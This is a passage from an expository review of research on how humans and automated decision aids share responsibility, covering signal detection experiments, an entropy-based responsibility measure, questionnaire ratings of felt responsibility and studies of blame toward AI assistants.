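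Everyone worked with two systems, for 100 trials each. The first 50 trials with each system were for learning, and the results come from the other 50. In the first experiment, Douer and Meyer gave half the students a d′ of 1 and the other half 2.3 by changing how much the heights of good and defective items overlapped. Each student used a weak system and a strong one. In the second experiment, all the students had a d′ of 1 and both systems had a d′ of 2.3, but one system had the loose threshold.

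| Experiment | User's d′ | System | Theoretical | Measured | If users ignored the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 69% | 77% | 99% |
| First | 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| First | 2.3 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 87% | 85% | 94% |
| First | 2.3 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 47% | 60% | 77% |
| Second | 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 73% | 85% | 98% |
| Second | 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 12% | 43% | 94% |

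The last column gives the calculated, rather than observed, share for a user with the stated d′ who kept the cutoff at zero whatever the colour of the light.

The differences are all in the direction the theory predicts. Measured responsibility was lower with the stronger system and higher among the more skilled inspectors, and it rose steeply when the system had the loose threshold. But the effects of sensitivity were smaller than predicted. Replacing the weak system with the strong one should have lowered the share by 57 points for the less skilled inspectors and 40 for the more skilled ones, but it fell by 31 and 25.

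Douer and Meyer conclude that people mostly came close to the theoretical values, except when weak inspectors used a strong system with a matching criterion. The last column suggests that this exception is less unusual than it seems. The weak inspectors in the second row were about 40% of the way from the ideal share to the share of someone who ignores the light, compared with 43% for the skilled inspectors with the strong system and 48% for the users of the loose system. The 34-point gap is so large mainly because those two shares are furthest apart for a weak inspector with a strong system. Only the skilled inspectors with the weak system were close to the ideal.

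### Half the necessary shift

On average, the weaker inspectors moved their cutoffs to about −1 and +1, instead of the ideal −1.95 and +1.95. With cutoffs of −1 and +1, the calculation for the ideal inspector gives an 89% chance of rejection after red, a 9% chance after green, and a responsibility of about 46%. The less extreme cutoffs are therefore enough to explain the measured 46% and 43%.

An inspector with these cutoffs would overrule the light on 97 items in 1,000, while the ideal inspector would overrule it on 16. The inspector would be right on 39 of the 97 and wrong on 58. Accuracy would be 85.5%, compared with 87.8% for the ideal inspector and 87.5% for someone who never looked at the rectangle. A 34-point difference in responsibility thus corresponds to a difference of just over two points in accuracy.

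The students also had little reason to care. Following the light would have earned such an inspector about five more points per 100 items, but these were worth less than half a shekel because points only improved a student's chances in a lottery for 100 shekels (about $29) within each group.

Douer and Meyer attribute the small shifts to overconfidence. The cutoffs alone cannot show this, because users who misjudge the light can set the same cutoffs as users who overestimate their own d′. One inspector might know that her d′ is 1 but act as if a red light were right 64% of the time and a green one 80%, hardly better than the weak system. Another might judge the light correctly but believe that his own d′ is almost 2. Both would put their cutoffs at −1 and +1 and have the same measured responsibility.

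### Effective sensitivity

To find out what went wrong in each condition, Douer and Meyer also calculated the effective sensitivity, d′_eff. This is the d′ of a single detector that would make the same final decisions as the human and the system together:

d′_eff = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of defective items that the inspector finally rejected, and F is the share of intact items finally rejected. The formula does not use the light's colour. Douer and Meyer compare the result with the best possible value and then look at the gap between the two cutoffs.

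| User's d′ | System | Best d′_eff | Observed d′_eff | Best cutoff gap | Observed cutoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 (both experiments) | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 0.03 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.7 |

(Douer and Meyer give Meyer and Kuchar's approximation for the best value, but they print the subtracted term as 0.3 d′_H² d′_A². For two detectors with a d′ of 2.3, that would give a combined sensitivity of 1.5, which is worse than either alone. With 0.3 d′_H d′_A the formula gives the 3.0 in the table, so the squares are almost certainly a misprint.)

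For weak inspectors with the strong, matched system, cutoffs of −1 and +1 imply an effective sensitivity of 2.1, and the observed value was 2.0. The small shifts in cutoff therefore explain most of the loss.

The skilled inspectors with the weak system had exactly the right cutoff gap and nearly the right responsibility, but their effective sensitivity was 2.1, when they should have managed 2.3 without any help. They seem to have given the light the right weight but judged the rectangles less well than the design assumed, as if their own d′ were about 1.9. This is quite possible, because Douer and Meyer set the overlap of the rectangles but ran no trials without a light to show how well people could tell them apart. A person whose measured responsibility is close to the theoretical one may therefore still be making poor decisions.

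### The system with the loose threshold

With the system that had a β of 0.03, the students' average cutoff after a red light was −0.1, close to the ideal of −0.4. After a green light, it was +0.6, far short of the ideal of about +4.5. An inspector with a cutoff of +0.6 rejects about 14% of the green items. Out of 1,000 items, the inspector throws away 29 good ones to catch less than one defective one.

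Only about 20% of the trials had a green light, so this under-reliance had a limited effect on the students' overall share, which was 85% instead of 73%. The error in the cutoff gap (4.3) was more than twice as large as with the matched system (1.9), yet the error in responsibility was less than half as large. Douer and Meyer count this in favour of the entropy measure, because it accounts for how often each colour appears. Their argument is reasonable, especially as moving a cutoff from +2.5 to +4.5 changes almost no decisions.

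However, the figure of +0.6 probably exaggerates the problem. Each student saw 20 defective items in the assessed block, and the system missed only 0.4% of defects. Fewer than one student in ten would have seen a defective item with a green light, and the others had no hit rate from which to calculate a cutoff. A common remedy is to add half a case to each count, which would give a student who accepted every green item a cutoff of about +0.85.

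The responsibility score is calculated without a hit rate, so it can be used to check the reported cutoff after green. If the cutoff after red was −0.1, the score would be 91% with the reported cutoff of +0.6 after green, and 80% if the students accepted every green item. The measured score was 85%, so the students probably did reject some green items without good reason, but fewer than the reported cutoff suggests.

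### Correlation and agreement

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between theoretical and measured responsibility across the six group means. They take this as evidence that the model describes real as well as ideal behaviour.

A correlation shows how closely the points follow a straight line, but not whether it is the right line. A bathroom scale that showed half of everyone's weight would correlate perfectly with an accurate one. The best line through the six points is approximately

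measured = 37% + 0.58 × theoretical

If people behaved like ideal users, the intercept would be 0 and the slope 1. The average error is about 17 percentage points and the largest is 34. The concordance coefficient, which is like a correlation but is also lower when the paired values differ, is about 0.71 for the same six points.

The six means cover only five different conditions, because the second experiment repeated one from the first. The repeated condition gave 43%, compared with 46% the first time, which is good evidence that the large gap is real. But averaging over 30 people removes most of the variation between them, so a correlation of group means shows little about how well the model would predict one inspector's share.

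Designers can probably still rely on the model to predict which of two systems will leave users with the larger share of responsibility, at least for tasks like this one. Its prediction of the share itself is least accurate when the system is much better than its user. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person's unique contribution beside such a system will almost inevitably be small. This is true of the ideal user, but their students took a share of more than 40% and made the decisions worse by doing so.

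### Overconfidence, teamwork or copying

Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, tested the overconfidence explanation more directly. Eighty students sorted products by the length of bars, first alone and then with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Their own d′ averaged 1.8, compared with 2.6 for the better aid and 1.05 for the worse one. Everyone practised with feedback, but only half kept receiving it during the 200 test trials.

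| Aid | Feedback | Ideal shift in each direction | Compliance | Reliance | Combined d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Yes | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Right 90% of the time | No | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Right 70% of the time | Yes | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Right 70% of the time | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.6 |

(The ideal shifts come from the two-cutoff rule, with the students' average d′.)

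Students who said they were confident after working alone did not use the aid less. Those who trusted the aid more after practice relied on it more, though the correlation was modest (0.31). Wiczorek and Meyer therefore doubt that overconfidence is the main cause. They suggest that people see the task as teamwork, and so feel they should contribute something themselves and also take some of their partner's advice, however good or bad it is. This would explain why students used the better aid too little and the worse one too much. But the explanation remains a guess, because nobody asked the students whether they thought of the aid as a teammate.

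The students probably did not overuse the worse aid, either. Under the two-cutoff rule, even an aid less sensitive than its user should get some weight, and with feedback the students gave it about the right amount. Wiczorek and Meyer reason that the students should have ignored the aid because it was less sensitive than they were, and that using it lowered their combined d′ from 1.8 to 1.6. But if the students had given the aid the same weight and judged the bars as well as before, their combined d′ would have been nearly 2.0.

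Something else must have gone wrong. The students may have looked at the bars less carefully once they had help. Meyer and Kuchar mention a similar case, an older experiment by Ingleby in which people with a highly valid visual cue seemed to pay less attention to a sound that was easier to detect. Or the students may have copied the aid on some of the items. Copying it on about a quarter of them, chosen without regard to the bars, would produce a combined d′ of 1.6 and look like a cutoff shift of about 0.4.

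*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) found that copying of this kind is hard to distinguish from a shift in the cutoff. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images made of random dots were mainly orange or mainly blue. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before each image. The instructions said the aid was right 93% of the time, so nobody had to learn this from experience. Each person also did 100 trials without the aid, which measured their own sensitivity directly.

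The aid raised people's d′ by 0.54 on average. It would have risen by another 0.29 if the more sensitive of the two detectors had made every decision. Their average cutoffs were −0.54 and +0.60, about half of the ideal ±1.19. Applying the entropy ratio to these figures gives a measured share of about 44%, compared with 25% for an ideal user. Bartlett and McCarley did not calculate responsibility, but their results show the same excess as the factory experiments.

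Bartlett and McCarley then compared several models of how people had used the aid. A model with two cutoffs that were too close together fitted the data almost exactly as well as one in which people who disagreed with the aid deferred to it at random. The random-deferral model fitted only if some people almost never deferred, others almost always did, and the rest were spread evenly in between. Bartlett and McCarley find this implausible and prefer the two-cutoff model. They suggest testing the models on images of varying difficulty, because people who weigh the evidence should overrule the aid mostly when the image is clear, while people who defer at random should overrule it equally often whether or not the image is clear.

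The difference matters for training. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) reaches the same all-or-nothing rule described earlier for alarms: users who cannot tell when the aid is likely to be wrong should either always follow its advice or always ignore it. Someone who defers at random would benefit from this rule straight away, but someone who gives the evidence too little weight might instead learn to rely more on the aid.

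Better displays and modest incentives have not solved the problem. In two of the three dot experiments, the aid also showed how strong its evidence was, and people did no better than with a plain verdict. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, Bartlett and McCarley varied how the aid presented its advice and found no effect on how much people relied on it. Feedback helped Wiczorek and Meyer's students with the better aid, but the students in the factory experiments got feedback after every trial and still shifted their cutoffs too little.

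A later study, *Leaving money on the table* (Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025), varied task difficulty and the aid's reliability. Participants fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. This fits the factory results, where weak inspectors with the strong system had the largest excess share.

People can gain a lot from a good aid even when their use of it falls well short of the ideal. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids with a reliability of 85% or 96% improved people's judgements, while one with a reliability of 60% did not. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also reports clear benefits from automated cues in a shape-sorting task when the task was difficult.

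### When noise counts as responsibility

The coin-tosser's score of 100% is a serious objection when the measure is applied to real users, because some of what they do is noise. They press the wrong button, forget what the colours mean or stop paying attention. The score matters little in the theory, since no ideal user would toss a coin.

Douer and Meyer's original model assumes no internal noise, so it attributes whatever the machine's output leaves uncertain to the human's own information and judgement. When the model is applied to actual behaviour, every accidental button press also adds to the person's measured share of responsibility. If the ideal weak inspector pressed a random button on one item in ten, that share would rise from 12% to about 35%, while accuracy would fall from 87.8% to 84%.

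Random presses on about one item in six would bring the share to 45%, as high as the measured value. The responsibility score alone cannot distinguish random pressing from timid cutoffs, but effective sensitivity helps. Random pressing on that scale would give a d′_eff of 1.8, while cutoffs of −1 and +1 would give 2.1. The students' 2.0 is closer to the second figure, so timid cutoffs probably account for most of their excess share, perhaps along with a few careless responses.

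A defender of the measure could reply that people can be causally responsible for an outcome without being useful. An inspector who rejects items at random still determines which ones the factory throws away, and a guard who falls asleep may be responsible for the burglary. A score of 100% would then correctly describe who or what settled the outcome. But on this reading a high score alone does not indicate a meaningful human role, and Douer and Meyer also recommend the measure for that purpose. To show such a role, a researcher would have to report the score together with accuracy or effective sensitivity.

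The score is undefined for somebody who always gives the same answer, as it was for the operator who should never act, and it is unstable close to that point. An inspector who accepts all 50 items has no score, but one who accepts 49 and rejects one red item has a share of about 82%, or 89% if the rejected item is green. Uniform or nearly uniform answers were unlikely in the factory, where 40% of the items were defective, but many operators work for weeks without acting on an alarm.

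Finally, the measure assumes that behaviour is stable, but learning or fatigue can change it. For example, a weak inspector might ignore the strong system's light for the first half of a shift, notice how good it is, and always follow it for the second half. The inspector's share is 94% in the first half and zero in the second, an average of 47%. Pooling the whole shift gives 68%, because the mixture is harder to predict than either habit.

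Douer and Meyer dealt with this in the laboratory by setting aside the practice block and keeping the other block short. For longer records, they suggest calculating the measure repeatedly and checking whether it converges. But short stretches provide small samples, which tend to make behaviour look more predictable than it is. An inspector with cutoffs of −1 and +1 would have an average measured responsibility of about 44% over 50 items, but about 33% over ten.

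## Subjective responsibility, the share people believe they have

Subjective responsibility is a person's impression of how much they contributed. The students in the factory experiments formed this impression without seeing their measured shares, which Douer and Meyer calculated afterward. Researchers usually record subjective responsibility by asking people how much they agree with a few statements. It can affect how people work, because an operator who feels superfluous may stop paying attention, or may interfere more than necessary to feel useful.

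### Six statements about an inspection

After 100 items with a system, each student in Douer and Meyer's two experiments rated six statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Slightly shortened, the statements were:

| Statement | What Douer and Meyer took it to measure |
|---|---|
| The system could distinguish intact items from faulty ones | The system's ability |
| I could distinguish them by myself | The student's own ability |
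| I used the system's indications to select an action | Own responsibility (reversed) |
| I relied more on the system's indications than on my own abilities | Own responsibility (reversed) |
| The system contributed little, and I could have performed similarly without it | Own responsibility |
| A human aided by this system remains responsible for the classification process | Another person's responsibility |

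Douer and Meyer calculated a score for own responsibility by reversing the ratings for using the system and relying on it, so that 7 became 1, and averaging them with the rating for being able to perform similarly without it. A student with a low score used the light, relied on it more than on their own eyes, and doubted that they could have done as well alone.

None of these three statements uses the word "responsible". The students answered them consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (which is close to 1 when answers to several items are strongly correlated) of 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.82 in the second. The statements therefore seem to measure one thing, but "felt independence from the system" would describe it better than "responsibility", because a student could think that she hardly needed the light and also that the factory was responsible for any mistakes.

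The statement about performing similarly without the system comes closest to the idea of a contribution, but it concerns whether the inspector needs the system. Douer and Meyer interpret the entropy ratio as the inspector's unique share, which is about whether the inspector adds anything beyond what the system provides. If both are perfect, the inspector can truthfully claim not to need the system, yet the ratio is zero. "The system could have performed similarly without me" would have matched the model better, but it was not on the questionnaire.

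Only the statement about another person contains the word "responsible", and there the word probably suggests a duty. Saying that a human "remains responsible" for a process is close to saying that the process is still their job, whatever the machine contributes.

### The same pattern at an unknown level

The table sets the average ratings beside the theoretical and measured shares.

| User's d′ | System | Theoretical | Measured | Own responsibility (1–7) | Another person's responsibility (1–7) |
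|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 1.0, β = 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| 2.3 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 0.03 (second experiment) | 73% | 85% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 1.0 | d′ = 2.3, β = 1 (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The students' ratings of their own contribution correlated strongly with their measured responsibility (0.94 across the six group means). Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution with each system quite accurately.

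The same six ratings have an even higher correlation, 0.98, with the theoretical shares, which describe an ideal user rather than these students. This does not establish that the students sensed the ideal share, because all three measures fall when the system suits its user better, and six means are too few to show which of the other two measures the ratings follow.

Douer and Meyer also compared the measures after normalising them, and in the second experiment the normalised ratings and shares were identical. They do not say how they normalised the scores, but the method must have removed differences in both average and spread, because the students' ratings of another person (5.2 and 4.0) also matched their ratings of themselves (4.2 and 2.3) once normalised. With only two scores in each set, such a method always gives identical results as long as the same system has the higher score in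 both sets. The normalised scores would still have matched exactly if the students had rated their own responsibility at 6.9 and 6.8.

The close match in the first experiment is more informative because there were four means to compare. The ratings and the measured shares have a similar pattern across conditions, but this cannot show that people know the size of their share, because normalising removes the information about size. The result would have been the same if every student had given a rating one point lower.

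There is also no agreed way to convert a rating into a share. If 1 stood for 0% and 7 for 100%, the 2.3 in the last row would mean 22%, about half the measured 43% but well above the ideal 12%. On this conversion, the students underestimated their measured share in every condition, by 21 percentage points on average. But they had no reason to read the scale this way, and the entropy ratio is not intuitive. A student with a measured share of 47% might remember overruling the light on only five of 50 items and reasonably feel that she had made a tenth of the decisions.

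Normalising also hides the fact that the students rated another person 1.0 to 1.8 points higher than themselves in every condition. This could mean that people hold others to a higher standard, or only that they agree more readily with "remains responsible" than with statements about not needing the light. The experiments cannot separate these explanations because the wording changed along with the person being rated. They therefore give little support to Douer and Meyer's conclusion that people judge others much as they judge themselves.

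### Perceived quality and actual contribution

To find out where the ratings came from, Douer and Meyer used mediation analysis, the method that trust researchers use to ask whether trust explains the effect of false alarms. They divided the effect of the experimental condition on subjective responsibility into the parts that went through measured responsibility, through the student's opinion of the system and through the student's opinion of their own ability. Their coefficients imply these shares of the total effect:

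| Route | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived quality of the system | 36% | 71% |
| Measured responsibility | 20% | 21% |
| Perceived own ability | 15% | 2% |
| None of these | 29% | 6% |

(The 2% is not statistically distinguishable from zero, as one would expect when all the students in the second experiment had the same d′.)

Douer and Meyer infer that people judge their contribution mainly by how good the system seems, and less by what they did. This is plausible because a student who has watched a light be right for 100 items knows that it is good but would find it much harder to keep track of their own influence over those items.

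The analysis cannot establish this, though. As with trust and compliance, the causal order is uncertain, since a student may think well of the light because they followed it. The students also rated the system and their own part on the same questionnaire and scale, so a tendency to choose high numbers, or having just lost a lot of points, may affect both ratings.

Some of the link comes from the wording of the questions, since it would be odd to agree strongly that a system can tell good items from bad and then agree that it contributed little. Measured responsibility has no such overlap in wording, and it contains considerable chance variation because it comes from only 50 decisions. Chance variation in a mediator usually makes its share of the effect look smaller than it is. Actual contribution may therefore account for more than 20% of the effect, but there is no way to tell from these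 data how much more.

An experiment could separate the routes by changing one at a time. Researchers might give all participants the same system, tell half of them that experts had praised it, and then compare participants who had used it in the same way. Or they could tell half the participants their measured share before asking for ratings. Douer and Meyer recommend such feedback to help operators and managers judge responsibility better, but they did not test it.

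In the second experiment, students rated the matched system's ability to distinguish items at 5.9 and their own at 4.1. They knew the system was better, but still moved their cutoffs only half as far as they should have. If overconfidence was the cause, they underestimated either how far behind the system they were or how much weight to give a better judge.

The system with the loose threshold was rated only 3.6. Its d′ was the same as the matched system's, but the students could see how often it was right, which was only 61% of items, compared with 87% for the matched system. Ratings also depended on what people had seen before. Skilled inspectors gave the weak system 5.2 if they used it first, but 3.1 if they had already used the strong one.

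### Watching someone else decide

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, put 60 engineering students into pairs of an actor, who made the decisions, and an observer, who only watched. Both rated the same behaviour. The actor inspected items with a d′ of 1, helped first by one system and then by the other. The observer sat behind the actor and could see the rectangles, the light, the actor's choices and the results. Afterwards the two filled in questionnaires in different parts of the laboratory. The statements resembled those in the factory experiments but were about "the human", so the wording was the same for both.

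| | Weak system (d′ = 1.0) | Strong system (d′ = 2.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical responsibility | 69% | 12% |
| Measured responsibility | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of the actor's responsibility (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's responsibility (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers did not give the actors more responsibility overall, but their ratings differed less between the two systems, by 1.1 points compared with 2.0 for the actors' own ratings. A final question about which system the human had relied on more gave a similar result. The actors averaged 6.2 on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers meant more reliance on the strong system, and the observers averaged 5.0, which corresponds to "slightly more".

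Douer and Meyer connect this with the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and neglect their situation. On this account, the observers focused on the actor and gave too little weight to the quality of the light.

The observers may have known less than the actors. Judging by the average response rates, the actors overruled the strong system on about 15% of items and the weak one on about 29%. On the other items the actor and the light agreed, and an observer could not see whether the actor had followed the light or would have made the same choice anyway. The actor had at least some idea which it was. People who know less have good reason to give less extreme ratings, so the smaller difference need not come from bias.

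The evidence of bias is clearer among the actors. They rated the weak system's ability to tell items apart at about 3.7 and their own at 4.3, although both had a d′ of 1. The average response rates also imply that the actors' final decisions, made with the weak system's help, were right about 69% of the time, the same as the system alone. Douer and Meyer suggest that people attribute a machine's errors to its nature but excuse their own as bad luck.

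Observers who saw the weak system first rated it 5.0 and the actor's ability about 4.4. Douer and Meyer take this to mean that these observers blamed the actor for most of the bad outcomes. But the difference was not statistically significant, and the actor and the system were in fact about equally good.

### The operator and the managers

Observers at a real workplace have more at stake than students in a laboratory. In the cheese factory described earlier, the ideal operator flushes a container after every alert, so the operator's theoretical share is zero. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) also reports what people at that factory believed. The researchers described three faults to a control-room operator, a shift manager, a production line worker, the quality assurance manager and the chief financial officer. All five then judged the actions and responsibility of the control-room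 worker in the story.

In one story, set on a busy morning, the control room gets an alert that a container is empty and needs cleaning. The shift manager filled that container half an hour earlier but is away on another task. Five minutes later, a line worker rushes in to say there has been a mistake and production must stop.

The operator thought that the worker in the first story had acted mostly correctly and bore little responsibility for the losses. People in other roles at the plant saw that story very differently. The production line worker is also reported to have agreed with the operator, presumably about one of the other stories. Douer and Meyer later summarised the study as showing that managers held control-room operators more responsible for bad outcomes than was justified.

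The study included only one person in each function, so it cannot show that managers in general think this way. Any of the five may have had unusual views, and several stood to benefit from a particular answer. An operator benefits if people believe that operators who follow alerts are blameless. A shift manager might want to avoid the question of why the only person who knew that the container was full had left the room.

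Whether the managers were wrong also depends on what they meant by responsibility. The zero share is an average over all the alerts an ideal operator would receive, and it measures how much the operator's action adds to the alert. If the managers meant that cleaning the containers properly was the operator's job, the zero share doesn't show that they were wrong.

### When only one action is left

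The experiments so far compare systems that advise people, but a system can also limit what people can do. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten short videos, the drone had a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one, depending on the group. In the first nine videos, the correct action was always among those left. In the last, every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one.

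The participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7, followed by the same statement about the system and about its developer. People with only one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six. The groups with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly.

Contrary to the abstract, judgements of the AI's responsibility differed between the groups (H = 11.35, p < 0.01). In pairwise comparison, the difference was between the groups with one action and with six. Faas and colleagues write only that these judgements "varied more" with one action, so the direction of the difference is unclear. It was much smaller than the difference in felt responsibility (H = 98.87). Dividing each H by the number of participants minus one gives rough effect sizes of 0.04 and 0.36. Judgements of the developer's responsibility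 did not differ significantly.

People who had only one action therefore felt less responsible, but it is uncertain whether they passed any of that responsibility to the machine.

An entropy measure would have fallen gradually as the AI left fewer actions. If people chose equally often among the actions the AI left, and the AI left each action available equally often, the human share would be 100% with six actions, 77% with four, 39% with two and zero with one. The participants' feelings of responsibility fitted a threshold better, as if they had asked themselves whether they had any choice at all. A threshold is closer to the idea, described at the beginning, that being one of an event's causes is enough for causal responsibility.

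Faas and colleagues see this as good news for designers, who could remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as some meaningful choice is left. They also warn that designers might be tempted to offer pseudo-choices. The last video offered only pseudo-choices, because every action ended in a crash. People with several actions still felt more responsible, since they had no way of knowing that the alternatives were just as bad.

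The sudden drop may have another explanation. With one action left, anyone who accepted it got through the first nine videos without a crash. People in the other groups made more mistakes, and the number of mistakes did not differ significantly between having two, four and six actions, so accuracy changed at the same point as felt responsibility. When people with several actions said that they were responsible for "the crash", some may have been thinking of an earlier one that they really had caused. Naming the last crash in the questionnaire, or giving every group the same number of crashes, would settle this.

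People with only one available action could reject the AI's suggestion, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest they may have thought rejecting it was pointless, because doing nothing could not save the drone. Accepting was also the right choice in the first nine videos. An ideal user with a perfect aid would be expected to behave the same way, and the participants' low sense of responsibility was arguably correct.

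### Intelligent assistants and plain instruments

People may also divide responsibility differently depending on what they call the machine. In *Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023), 746 people read a short story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The car had an AI assistant that warned the driver by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and it was either on or off. The story ended with or without a crash. Participants rated the driver's and the assistant's responsibility from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

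When there was a crash, people rated the driver's responsibility 28 points lower if the assistant was on than if it was off, and the assistant's 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower with the assistant on, and the assistant's was 137 points higher. The assistant therefore got far more credit for a good outcome than blame for a bad one. Whether it communicated by voice or vibration made no difference. When asked directly, the same people said the assistant was a tool.

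These ratings do not behave like shares of a fixed total, since the assistant's rating rose three times as much as the driver's fell when there was no crash. The third study in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, found something closer to a trade-off, in which more blame for one agent went with less blame for the other, whether the agent was human or machine. The entropy ratio defines responsibility as a proportion, but people do not necessarily think of it that way.

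Longin and colleagues gave another 194 people the version with a crash, but described the warning system as an ordinary instrument without AI. The instrument's rating was 14 points lower when it was on than when it was off, whereas the AI's rating was 47 points higher. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with an AI but not with a plain tool, even if both give the same information.

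Calling the system "AI" clearly made people hold it more responsible, but it is uncertain whether the label also made them hold the driver less responsible. People rated the driver 17 points less responsible when the plain instrument was on, and 28 points less when the AI was on. Longin and colleagues treat the 17-point drop as no effect because their regression found none, but the confidence interval they report for it runs from about 6 to 29 points. That overlaps considerably with the interval for the AI, which runs from about 17 to 38. The two versions were also tested in separate studies, which makes the comparison less certain.

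People who make a decision themselves may feel differently from people who read about one in a story. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) used a dictator game, in which players decide how much money to share with someone who has no say. Each participant decided jointly with either another human or a machine. Participants' feelings of responsibility and guilt did not differ detectably between the two cases.

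This result does not rule out that people feel less responsible with a machine partner than alone. *Check the box!*, a paper about using AI to select job applicants, reports that diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it, also occurs with automated systems. If human and machine partners both weaken the feeling, an experiment that compares only those two would find no difference.

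### What people mean by "responsible"

Asking people directly whether they are "responsible" supplies the word missing from the factory questionnaire, but that word has several meanings. *Owning Decisions* separates three "faces" of responsibility that philosophers have distinguished: accountability, answerability and attributability. In that paper, accountability covers blame and legal sanctions, while attributability rests on the idea that actions express something about the agent. *Check the box!* defines accountability as the obligation to explain and justify a decision, and connects responsibility with the duty to complete a task. If specialists use the words so differently, a participant given a seven-point scale and no definition could mean almost any of these things.

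Judgments about car accidents suggest that people often mean something other than control when they speak of responsibility. *Not in Control, but Liable?* covers seven experiments with 2,668 participants, who judged accidents in which a car injured a pedestrian. The occupant was the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi or a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and never had control over the vehicle. People still held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, whether they took the occupant's point of view or an outsider's. They may have thought that somebody had to answer for the injury, and that with no driver in the car, the occupant was the nearest person.

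A single rating of responsibility would therefore be a poor measure of how much people think the human contributed. A drone overseer who gives a low rating could believe that they had no influence, that they could not have known, or that they should not be blamed, and each belief would call for a different change to the system.

*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes a study in which people separately rated how responsible a driver was, how aware of the situation she would be and whether she could take control successfully. Comparing these ratings shows when people blame a driver for a crash they do not think she could have avoided. Faas and colleagues also asked about causation ("I caused the drone to crash") and knowledge ("I could have foreseen the crash of the drone"). Answers to both questions differed between the groups, with a larger difference for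 causation.

To test whether people know the size of their contribution, researchers would need a question with a checkable answer. They could ask factory inspectors how many times they overruled the light in the last 50 items, and how many of those times they were right. The computer records the true numbers, so researchers could check the answers without any normalising. However, an inspector might know both numbers and still have no intuitive sense of an entropy ratio.

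The timing of the question matters too. A rating after 100 items mixes the decisions in which a student followed the light with those in which she overruled it, and the two may feel very different. She can blame the machine after following a wrong light, but only herself after overruling a correct one. If people expect to feel worse after overruling a correct light, they might protect themselves by following a light they doubt, and their measured responsibility would fall for a reason unrelated to the evidence. None of the experiments described here compared how responsible people felt after following advice with how responsible they felt after overruling it. In the factory task, a single question after each error would be enough to start.

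## Responsibility for a single past decision

An inspector could be asked how responsible she felt for one error, but there would be no measured share to compare with her answer, because the entropy ratio is calculated from a distribution of actions and a single decision supplies only one. Disciplinary hearings and lawsuits, however, are mostly about single decisions. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of over $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals, and an inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its own risk systems. The chief executive and the co-heads of the equities team resigned. Douer and Meyer begin their 2023 paper on past events with this case, and ask whether people who ignore a warning should always have to resign when things go wrong.

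### Why an average cannot settle one case

The weaker inspector with the strong, matched system bears an average of 12% of the responsibility if she uses the light ideally. Over 1,000 items she makes about 122 errors. In about 116 of them she follows a wrong light, and in the other six she overrules a correct one. Her part in the two kinds of error is different, but the 12% is an average over all the items and does not show which kind a particular error was.

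Courts face a similar problem when someone blames a chemical for an illness. *Causality and Association* (2007) separates general causation (whether the chemical can cause the illness at the level of exposure in question) from specific causation (whether it caused this person's illness). *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) explains how little group data can establish about specific causation. For example, suppose 30% of people in a trial recover from a headache after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Ann took aspirin and recovered. Out of every 30 people who recover with aspirin, at most 12 would have recovered anyway, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is at least 60%. It could be as high as 100%, because aspirin might prevent recovery in exactly the people who would have recovered without it. The trial cannot exclude this, since nobody can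 observe the same headache both with and without the pill.

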